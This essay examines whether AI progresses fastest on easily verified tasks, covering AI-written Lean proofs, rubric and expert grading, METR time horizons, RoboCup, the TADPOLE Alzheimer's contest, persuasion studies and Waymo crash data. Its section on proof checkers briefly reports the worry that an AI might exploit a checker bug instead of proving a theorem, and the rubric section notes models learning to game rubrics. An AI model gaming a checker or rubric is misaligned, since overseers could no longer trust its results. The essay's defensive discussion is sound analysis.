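Wei turned the same reasoning into a general law in 2025. He claimed that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to check and, more boldly, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei argues that anyone who can verify solutions can build a training environment. His five conditions are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checks are fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely follows a solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked. When all five hold, a neural network can take many learning steps, and each step carries a lot of information.

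Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google program that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, so all five conditions hold. Fitting a system too closely to one test question is a fault in ordinary machine learning, but it was fine here because the only goal was to answer that question.

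The evidence for the law is weaker than the examples suggest. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains few of the hard-to-verify tasks needed to test whether such tasks are harder to train for. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was impossible. Wei did make one riskier prediction, that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions would be solved within a few years.

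### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematics has since gone at least as well as Wei expected. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a large collection of results, published on October 6, 2026, from a model the company used internally. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems in the collection. The model solved 63 per cent of them completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

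OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on roughly one in eleven. Although that would be a terrible record for an engineer designing bridges, it hardly matters in mathematics as long as someone can easily tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes three more discoveries, which the company announced on October 26. One settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. Less than four weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

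Proof checkers had existed for decades, but people rarely used them for major theorems because translating a proof into code was too laborious. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had produced in 11 days. Line counts aren't a fair measure of difficulty, since machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded; the company Math Inc. cut one of its own from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But AI had made the translation far less laborious, so a much larger part of mathematics acquired a crisp metric.

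A Lean proof doesn't meet all of Wei's conditions, because a near miss gets no credit. Training on easier problems that the model sometimes solves can make up for the lack of partial credit.

### What does a proof checker certify?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid?

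Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean using its standard type for natural numbers, which includes zero. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as properly written. No proof of it could pass the checker, but if the mistake had made the statement easier to prove instead of false, a proof of the wrong theorem could have passed.

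An expert can spot such a slip in a two-line statement. But just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to handle because Mathlib already included its statement.

Many of OpenAI's October theorems had not received this kind of scrutiny. On Xena, Buzzard writes that of 290 that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. By then it had also retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

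When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question is meant to catch code that proves something other than the theorem it is presented as proving. A dishonest author could also add the desired theorem as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Sutherland checked that the Riemann proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

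The fourth question concerns the checker, which is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI asked for a proof might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an AI try this unless someone had asked it to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it and the other checkers on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

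Even after all four answers were yes, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood the proof. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret them. A mathematician who reads a proof hopes to learn an idea that will help with the next problem, and Lean doesn't measure whether a proof offers one.

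### Marking essays by the point

Most office work can't be checked mechanically the way a Lean proof can, and AI companies have tried to score it more consistently. One approach is a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain or avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for judging the replies. Suppose a message describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −6 for suggesting the person wait until morning. A reply that advises an ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores 10 out of a possible 15, or 67 per cent.

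OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 per cent on HealthBench, and the older GPT-4o scored 32 per cent. A language model marked the answers, which made scoring cheap and fast, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But doctors had already made the difficult judgements when they chose which points to mark, and another group might have chosen differently.

Rubrics can also supply rewards for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and got better results than from a single overall score. A model trained this way may still learn to mention everything on the rubric, whether or not its advice is good.

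OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, used expert graders instead. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a human's without knowing which was which. At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. So progress can be fast even when people have to judge the results. But GDPval's tasks were tidier than the work usually is, because each came with full instructions and ended with one finished document.

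### Does ability follow ease of scoring?

If Wei is right, models should be improving fastest where checking is easiest, and broadly they are. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code without external tools. But WeirdML is also scored automatically, so ease of scoring can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of setup, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

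METR measures models by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America, the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated those results with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

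Results on METR's judgement tasks were poorer. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. The improvement suggests that some ability carries over from checkable work, or that companies have found other ways to train for judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, which seems likely with only a handful of human graders.

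A common objection to such measurements is that they leave out the untidy parts of a job. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks a machine can mark favour clearly defined tasks. One reconstruction of METR's trend gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's own data show, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. The ratio depends heavily on how he extended METR's trend. It is more certain that the trend overstates the horizon, because OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

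OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finish their work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these are not random samples of research work.

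Agents' success rates on different types of task don't fit Wei's law very neatly. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, which can involve deciding whether an odd-looking curve matters, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, although code is supposed to be the easy case. One possible reason is that such code has to work inside a large system, under heavy traffic and on particular hardware, and a few unit tests show little about whether it will. Monitoring may also be simpler work, since many runs need no action. If so, "code" is too broad a category, and success depends on whether somebody has built an accurate, easy-to-run test for the particular job.

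## Does a clear score cause success?

Many of AI's best-known successes came on problems with clear scores, but that doesn't show that the scores caused the successes. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

The feedback explanation is that people and programs improve faster when they can quickly see whether a change has helped. If so, progress on an old problem should speed up after somebody finds a good way to measure it, even if the budget and the computers stay the same.

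The structure explanation is that the features that make a problem easy to score also make it easy to solve. Chess has exact rules, a small board and nothing hidden from either player. These features make it easy to tell who has won, and they also let a program represent every position exactly and search ahead. If so, researchers should be able to solve problems like chess whether or not anyone holds contests, and adding a score to a messier problem should do little to help them solve it.

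The resources explanation is that a score attracts money and talented people, because funders can see what they are paying for and students can show that a result is worth publishing. If these resources drive progress, problems should advance when they are well funded and stall when they are not, whether or not they have an agreed score.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Koch and Peterson, for example, say that metrics both give clear signals of progress and let the field absorb new talent quickly.

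### Decades of waiting

If a clear score were enough, success should follow soon after somebody introduces one. Sometimes it did, but several famous problems took decades.

| Problem | Starting point | Result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving across a desert | DARPA's first race, 2004 | Five vehicles finish, 2005 | 19 months |
| Predicting film ratings | Netflix Prize, 2006 | A team reaches the target, 2009 | Almost 3 years |
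| Transcribing speech | DARPA's first test, 1987 | Everyday use on phones, about 2011 | About 25 years |
| Predicting protein structure | First CASP, 1994 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 26 years |
| Beating the world chess champion | First forecasts, late 1950s | Deep Blue, 1997 | About 40 years |
| Beating the human world champions at football | RoboCup's goal, 1997 | Not yet | 29 years so far |

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The date when speech recognition succeeded is a matter of judgement, since shops sold dictation programs in the 1990s, long before most people talked to their phones.

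The waits also depend on how ambitious the target was. Netflix asked for 10% less error than its existing program made, while the chess forecasters were thinking of beating the best player in the world. The table therefore can't show which scores worked best, only that researchers can have a good score for decades without getting the result they want.

Slow computers and scarce data explain much of the delay. The speech programs of 1987 were so slow that nobody would have bought them even if they had made no mistakes. No machine of the 1950s could have searched as fast as Deep Blue. When CASP began, the Protein Data Bank held only a few thousand structures, a small fraction of the number available to train AlphaFold 2.

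RNA is the clearest case because CASP tests it the same way it tests proteins, yet a good scoring method has not made up for the lack of examples.

The long waits are weaker evidence against the feedback explanation than they seem, because small gains can add up, as they did for chess programs. Protein prediction fits the explanation less well, because scores barely rose for years even though CASP gave teams a fresh test every two years. When new ideas finally raised the scores, CASP let everyone see quickly that they worked, but it did not supply those ideas.

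### Scored failures and unscored successes

A clear score might be necessary for success, sufficient for it, both, or neither. If it were both, the table's cells for success without a clear score and failure with one would be empty.

| | Success by 2026 | No success yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed score for the goal** | Chess, Go, protein structure | Football by humanoid robots, RNA structure |
| **No agreed score for the goal** | Conversation, image generation | Policy advice, as far as anyone can tell |

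The entries are examples, not a random sample, so counting them would prove nothing. The bottom right cell is hard to fill with confidence, because without an agreed score nobody can establish that a program has failed. But one good example of failure with a clear score and one of success without a clear score are enough to show that such a score is neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

### Football, the harder game

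Football has a clear score, but robots are still a long way from beating people at it. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), the competition's founders set their goal in 1997, the year Deep Blue won at chess. They wanted humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by 2050, and thought chess was too abstract to be challenging enough. The first humanoid contest, in 2002, had limited exercises instead of a full game. In 2010, according to Scientific American, RoboCup had five football leagues, including one for small wheeled robots and one for simulated players.

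On July 5, 2026, two teams of eleven humanoid robots played each other for the first time, in Incheon, South Korea. RoboCup reports that B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, by 4–0. It calls the game full-sized, but Electronics For You's *robocup advances autonomous robot football* explains that the robots were 95 centimetres tall and that the field was scaled to suit them. (It also assigns the 4–0 score to an earlier final between the same two teams.)

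The match was between robots, so it shows little about how they would do against people. Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) reports on a robot that can follow a moving ball, shoot from different directions and sometimes score against a human goalkeeper. That is impressive, but a national team also has ten outfield players moving around the pitch.

One reason for the slow progress is that a football score, though clear, takes a long time to produce. AlphaGo's value network needed 30 million games of Go. Playing that many football games at 45 minutes each, the length of the Incheon match, would take about 2,600 years of continuous play on one field. Engineers also learn little from the final score. If a team changes how its robots walk and then wins 2–1, the new walk may have helped, or the opposing goalkeeper may just have happened to fall.

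The goal has been the same since 1997, so it can't explain why humanoid football improved so much recently. But the robots have changed, and 刘 and 魏 (2026) report in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* that 38 teams at RoboCup 2026 used robots from one Chinese manufacturer, Booster Robotics, up from five the year before. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* that, according to Booster, teams used to build their robots from scratch and spent much of their effort on mechanics and basic movement, but can now concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork.

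Booster has robots to sell, but RoboCup's president also credits the combination of new hardware and AI, as quoted in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026). Simulation helped too. Electronics For You reports that B-Human developed its passing through deep reinforcement learning, and the robot that scored against a person had trained in a simulator, where it could fall repeatedly without damage.

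This fits the structure explanation, with one correction. A rule for deciding the winner is not much use to a learning program unless a computer can also simulate the problem without much computation. Go has both, but football had only the rule until simulators became good enough. A simulator helps mainly by giving engineers and programs quick results, though, which the feedback explanation would also predict. Robot football can't distinguish between the two explanations. It is stronger evidence that researchers can have an undisputed score for decades and still lack the machines they need.

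### Were conversation and pictures scored after all?

Companies have built conversation and image generation programs that work well enough for huge numbers of people to use them, even though neither task has a clear score. People have no agreed rule for choosing the best reply to a friend who has lost a job, or the best picture of a lighthouse in a storm.

A defender of clear scoring can reply that these programs did train on precise scores. Language models learned by predicting the next word, and then from a reward based on people's choices. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn by cleaning up damaged pictures. The training program takes a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel and asks a neural network to estimate the noise. The penalty is

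loss = average of (noise added − noise estimated)²

If the program raised a pixel's brightness by 0.3 and the network estimates 0.1, that pixel's penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. The program has the right answer because it added the noise itself. To make a new picture, the trained network starts with only noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description.

The reply is right about training, since a neural network of this kind needs some number to reduce. But that number measures something other than the goal. When the noise penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.03, someone still has to look at the pictures to tell whether they have become more beautiful, or whether the people in them have the right number of fingers.

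The reply also leaves clear scores unable to explain why some problems were solved before others. If any quantity that a program reduces in training counts as a clear score, then every neural network has one, including all those that failed. Training these systems requires a precise objective almost by definition, but that is different from claiming that success also requires an agreed measure of the final goal. The second claim is false, because systems for conversation and image generation succeeded without such a measure.

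Those two successes needed an enormous number of examples, and people had already put the text and captioned pictures on the internet for other reasons. They also needed a lot of money, which companies spent without an agreed measure of good conversation. That supports the resources explanation, but the proxy score helped too. Researchers could see next-word loss fall steadily as they enlarged their models, and they could show this to the people paying for the next model.

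### Sharing Alzheimer's data without a score

The ideal test of whether a clear score causes success would compare two similar research fields that share data in the same way, only one of which has a common score. Mark Liberman has pointed to something close to the field without a score, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). *Longitudinal Progression Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease with Tabular Foundation Model* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes ADNI as a public-private partnership launched in 2003. It follows volunteers for years and shares their brain scans, memory tests and other measurements with researchers, but sharing the data did not give those researchers a common task or metric.

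Many researchers used the data to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease. By 2020 they had tried dozens of methods, but it was hard to tell which worked best. Marinescu and colleagues (2020), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, explain that researchers had used different groups of patients, prepared the data differently and measured success differently. They had also used the same popular data so heavily that some methods might have fitted chance patterns in it. The speech researchers Liberman describes had much the same problem before DARPA's tests.

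There were some earlier contests, but each set a different task. In one, CADDementia, programs had to sort people into three groups from a brain scan, and the winner was right 63 per cent of the time, according to *Random forest prediction of Alzheimer's disease using pairwise selection*. *COMPASS* describes another, in which the task was to predict the change in scores on a memory and thinking test over two years. Nobody could combine those results into a single record of progress like the one DARPA's managers had made from word error rates.

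TADPOLE, announced in June 2017, was much closer to the common task framework. Teams had until November to forecast three things about ADNI volunteers for every month of the next five years: their diagnosis (normal, mildly impaired or probable Alzheimer's), their score on the ADAS-Cog13 test of memory and thinking, and the volume of the fluid-filled spaces in their brains, which grow as the brain shrinks. The organisers published their plan before collecting the test data, so nobody could have seen the answers. They received 92 sets of forecasts from 33 teams and later checked them against data from 219 people.

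For diagnosis, the winning program, Frog, scored 0.931 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1. Given two people with different diagnoses, it could tell which was which about 93 times out of 100. It clearly beat the best simple method the organisers tried, which scored 0.846. But most of the volunteers did not change much, and only 18 had moved to a worse diagnosis since their last visit in the previous phase of the study, so the test gives weaker evidence about predicting decline than the number of volunteers suggests.

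The best forecasts of brain fluid volume had about a quarter less error than the best simple method. For memory and thinking scores, the best team was off by an average of 4.70 points, while the luckiest of 100 random forecasts was off by 4.52. The organisers had made those random forecasts by adding noise to each person's last known results. Alzforum's *TADPOLE Challenge* reports that the organisers gave no prize in that category. Averaging all the entries cut the error to 3.75, so the teams had found some useful information between them, but no single program had enough of it.

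Drug trials often use cognitive tests to decide whether a treatment works, and Marinescu and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on this practice. Without a shared test of their methods, researchers could have kept publishing separate ways to predict cognitive scores and never learned that simple guesses did as well.

### Did the contest speed things up?

Later work suggests that TADPOLE gave researchers something to build on, but there is little sign of a surge like the one in protein prediction. The main idea of Frog, a method from 2017, was to turn each person's irregular history of visits into a fixed list of numbers, such as the latest, highest and lowest result and the rate of change. In 2025, Ding and colleagues combined that idea with a newer type of neural network. Their program did better than Frog on brain fluid volume, but Frog still did better on diagnosis, by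 0.926 to 0.914, and on cognitive scores.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, found more encouraging signs. They trained five programs on ADNI and tested them on 2,312 people from the United States, Australia and Singapore. A version of Frog that used a neural network did best overall, so an approach that had done well in the contest also worked elsewhere. They also mention AD Course Map, a program that had beaten 56 of TADPOLE's entries at predicting cognition, so researchers evidently made some progress even on the part of the contest that had gone worst.

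The contest's choice of what to forecast may explain part of the remaining difficulty. *PROMISE-AD* (2026) points out that TADPOLE mainly tested forecasts of results at scheduled visits, while a doctor or trial organiser may need to know when a patient is likely to develop dementia. Forecasts of that timing are harder to score, because some volunteers leave the study before anybody finds out whether or when they develop it.

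None of this shows whether progress became faster after 2017. That would require comparing the rates of improvement before and after, but nobody measured improvement consistently before the contest. Speech recognition has the same problem, since researchers used different tests to evaluate programs before 1987. A common score makes later progress visible, which can make the earlier years look less productive than they were.

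TADPOLE was also a limited test of what a clear score can do. It offered £30,000 in prizes, compared with Netflix's million dollars, and its main contest happened once, while DARPA tested its speech teams repeatedly. A long series of well-funded contests might have done more, or it might have reached the same limit sooner if the scans and blood tests don't contain enough information to predict how a person will do on a memory test two years later.

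### How much credit does the score deserve?

The best evidence that a clear score causes success comes from programs that learn from one. In AlphaZero and in language models trained on verifiable rewards, the score is part of the learning mechanism, so it almost certainly causes their improvement.

The evidence about research communities is weaker but still good. The 1980s speech tests and the 2012 ImageNet competition both led researchers to switch to methods that most of them had doubted. Money can't be the whole reason, because IBM's speech group was already using fixed tests before DARPA paid anyone to do so. But IBM was rich and had fast computers, so this example doesn't show what feedback can do on its own.

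Koch and Peterson go further, arguing that AI's most dramatic progress came "after, and largely because" the field let outsiders set its agenda and adopted narrow evaluation. The record supports the timing, but the causal claim is harder to defend, since computers became vastly faster during the same decades, and Koch and Peterson themselves attribute deep learning's victory to large datasets and advances in computing.

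There is probably no good way to work out what percentage of the credit belongs to the score. In 2012, AlexNet's makers needed graphics cards to train their network, labelled photographs to train it on, and a competition that could persuade sceptics. If any one of these had been missing, that year would have gone differently, so most of the credit could be given to any of them. Still, the order of events suggests that computing power and data largely determined when a problem became solvable, while a good score helped researchers notice when that had happened and agree on what to try next.

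## How far did this selection shape the list of superhuman successes?

People often show AI's progress by listing tasks on which machines have matched or beaten humans. The AI Index, a Stanford University group that tracks the field, began publishing such a list in 2017. The version in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* has 18 entries, from Othello to the detection of an eye disease. It predates today's language models, but it is useful here because nobody compiled it to make a point about scoring.

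### Eighteen milestones

The table sorts the entries by whether the scoring rule existed before the system, who or what applied the rule, and whether anyone compared the system with people.

| Entries | Rule older than the system? | Who or what applied it? | Human comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 games: Othello, checkers, chess, Jeopardy!, Atari, Go, poker, Ms. Pac-Man, capture the flag, Dota 2, StarCraft II | Yes, all 11 | The rules of the game, though people rule on the answers in Jeopardy! | 10 of 11 |
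| 3 tests with an answer key: ImageNet, telephone speech, protein structure | Yes, all 3 | A program comparing the output with labels, transcripts or laboratory structures | 2 of 3 |
| 3 medical tests: skin cancer, prostate cancer, diabetic eye disease | Partly | Researchers comparing diagnoses with biopsies or specialists' readings | 3 of 3 |
| 1 translation test: Chinese news into English | Yes | Bilingual people rating the translations | 1 of 1 |

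For 15 of the 18 entries, the game or test already existed, although DeepMind modified the game in which its programs played capture the flag, and OpenAI played Dota 2 with restrictions. The three medical entries are harder to code, and somebody else might code them differently. Doctors had long compared diagnoses with biopsies or with the opinions of senior specialists, but the researchers who built each system also put together its test. Every entry has some kind of scoring rule.

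Sixteen entries include a comparison with people. The exceptions are AlphaFold and Ms. Pac-Man, where a program reached the game's maximum score of 999,900 points. Many of the results fall well short of beating the best humans. OpenAI's Dota team had beaten amateurs but lost to professionals. The program for grading prostate cancer was right 70 per cent of the time, against an average of 61 per cent for general pathologists, and it did better than eight of the ten strong pathologists who graded every sample. Only the entries for Othello, checkers, chess and Go record a win over a reigning world champion or the top-ranked player.

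The list includes nothing on teaching, management or policy advice. Its compilers knew it was incomplete. AI Index (2018) had asked experts what to add, and Francesca Rossi of IBM raised common sense and the ability to sustain a dialogue.

These counts show that the list consists of scorable tasks, but not the reason. A task without a common score could not have been listed, however good AI was at it.

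The 2019 report also describes Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Its creators set five tasks using the same data, including recognising a character after seeing it once, drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters. After three years, researchers had made notable progress on recognition and less on the other four. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, said that it was difficult to define a suitable leaderboard for the whole challenge. Recognition is easy to score, which may be why researchers focused on it, but it may also have been the easiest of the five to solve.

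### Three filters

A problem gets onto a list of superhuman successes only if somebody attempts it, the attempt succeeds, and other people recognise the success. A clear score makes each of these more likely, and the effects build up quickly.

Suppose there are 1,000 worthwhile problems, of which 200 have a clear score and 800 don't. Researchers attempt 50 per cent of the scorable problems and 10 per cent of the others. Of the problems they attempt, they solve 20 per cent of the scorable ones and 10 per cent of the others. People then recognise 90 per cent of the successes on scorable problems and 10 per cent of the other successes.

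| | Scorable | Not scorable | Scorable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Attempts | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Real successes | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Recorded successes | 18 | 0.8 | 96% |

Scorable problems make up a fifth of the total but nearly all of the record. A list of 18 successes, all on scorable problems, is about what one would expect from these proportions.

The next table makes one filter at a time equally generous to both kinds of problem.

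| Change | Real successes (scorable, not) | Recorded successes (scorable, not) | Scorable share of real | Scorable share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 8 | 18, 0.8 | 71% | 96% |
| Researchers attempt 50% of both | 20, 40 | 18, 4 | 33% | 82% |
| Researchers solve 20% of both | 20, 16 | 18, 1.6 | 56% | 92% |
| People recognise 90% of both | 20, 8 | 18, 7.2 | 71% | 71% |

If researchers attempted half of the unscorable problems too, two thirds of the real successes would be on unscorable problems, but about four in five recorded successes would still be on scorable ones. The record shows the true share of each kind only when people recognise both kinds of success equally well.

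The effects multiply, so the ratio of scorable to unscorable successes on the record is

(200/800) × (50/10) × (20/10) × (90/10) = ¼ × 5 × 2 × 9 = 22.5

Swapping the 2 and the 9 would give the same answer, so a reader with only the list can't tell whether AI is bad at work that can't be scored or fairly good at it without anyone noticing.

There is good evidence that the first two filters exist. Hassabis's criteria rule out problems without a clear objective, and models trained on verifiable rewards improve at tasks a program can check. The third filter is harder to study, because the evidence for it would be abilities that people have overlooked.

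### Would anyone notice?

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines somebody in 1970 who measures chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. This would have worked well for decades. But by the late 1990s, a program's best move was not always the one a grandmaster would choose, so the graders would have started marking some good moves as mistakes. Chess researchers avoided this problem because they could measure programs by having them play each other.

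Medicine often has no such contest. Suppose doctors find cancer in 10 of 1,000 scans, and a program flags the same 10 and three more. If the program is graded against the doctors' readings, the extra three count as false alarms. If those three patients develop cancer within a year, the program was right and the doctors missed it, but nobody will know unless someone goes back and checks, which Manheim thinks is unlikely. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because a doctor who rejects a strange but excellent prescription never sees what it would have done.

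This argument suggests that people could miss superhuman ability, but it doesn't show that they have. Better evidence comes from studies that compared people with machines in areas with no agreed way to score performance.

### Persuasion and diagnosis

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

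People chose the answer Claude pushed 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would agree with them about 50 per cent of the time. For example, a person who gets 70 per cent of the questions right alone would agree with 70 per cent of the honest advice and 30 per cent of the dishonest advice. So Claude raised agreement by about 17.5 points above that baseline, and the humans raised it by about 10. Claude's lead was largest for wrong answers, which people chose 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude pushed them and 35.4 per cent when humans did. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not.

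The result is solid, but it doesn't show that Claude is a superhuman persuader. The human persuaders were paid volunteers from an online panel, and a good trial lawyer might have done much better. The researchers also got a clear result by turning persuasion into a task with a crisp metric, the choice between two answers.

Studies that measured persuasion differently got different results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, read 49 studies in full and found only seven that allowed a proper comparison with people. Some of these measured changes of opinion, some what people said they would do, and one how effective a message seemed. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference between models and humans was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but individual results varied a lot. The average is a poor guide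 to the models of late 2026, because the search ended in May 2025 and nine of the twelve comparisons used GPT-4 or an older model.

The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* explains why more studies might not settle the matter. It imagines a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but worse than a human at getting them to join a monastery. Nobody has a rule for combining those two abilities into one measure of persuasion. The essay argues that many of the skills employers want are more like persuasion than chess.

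Diagnosis is easier to score than the rest of a doctor's job, because a disease usually has a name and later tests can often confirm it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with several AI systems on about 150 primary-care cases. For choosing which tests to order, doctors scored 66.9 out of 100 and the AI systems between 72.1 and 90.3. For the first treatment, doctors scored 61.2 and the systems between 62.9 and 86.6. About 21 per cent of the doctors' cases received a poor or very poor rating, compared with about 5 per cent for Opus, one of Anthropic's models. These margins are large, and the best systems are probably better than typical doctors at this exercise. But the scale was exploratory, and it measured the quality of the plans, not whether patients would have recovered sooner.

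Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models do far better than individual doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but it also asks whether one doctor is a fair comparison, since a hospital would bring in specialists for such a case. The choice can change the result even when the metric is crisp. In one speech test that Lippmann describes, single listeners misheard 0.105 per cent of the spoken digit strings, while a majority vote of three listeners got only 0.01 per cent wrong. A machine with an error rate of 0.05 per cent would have beaten the average listener but made five times as many errors as the three listeners voting together.

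Some researchers are trying to test AI on work that is hard to score. Epoch AI describes a collaboration called CRUX, which evaluates systems "in real-world environments where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". An Epoch AI employee also had AI try parts of his job, including analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article.

### Counting crashes

Driverless cars are probably the best example of an ability that took years to establish. Everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, so the metric is fairly crisp, but injuries are rare. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

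A small fleet could not have shown that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles (an invented figure) and a driverless car has half that risk. After a million miles, the driverless car would have a 61 per cent chance of no injury crashes, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37 per cent chance, so nobody could tell the two apart. After 100 million miles, the safer car would have about 50 crashes and the other about 100, and luck would hardly ever produce a gap that large.

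Deaths are rarer still. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's 270 million miles. The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent deaths is therefore much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

Waymo compares its cars with typical drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than the most careful humans. Manheim also points out that the cars obey the speed limit. The crash record therefore can't show whether they could drive safely at speeds that would kill a human driver.

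### Solving a problem and posing one

In the conversation with Manyika where he gave his criteria for choosing problems, Hassabis also said he thought AI still couldn't come up with a conjecture as beautiful or meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He called solving a difficult problem impressive but considered this much harder, saying that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science".

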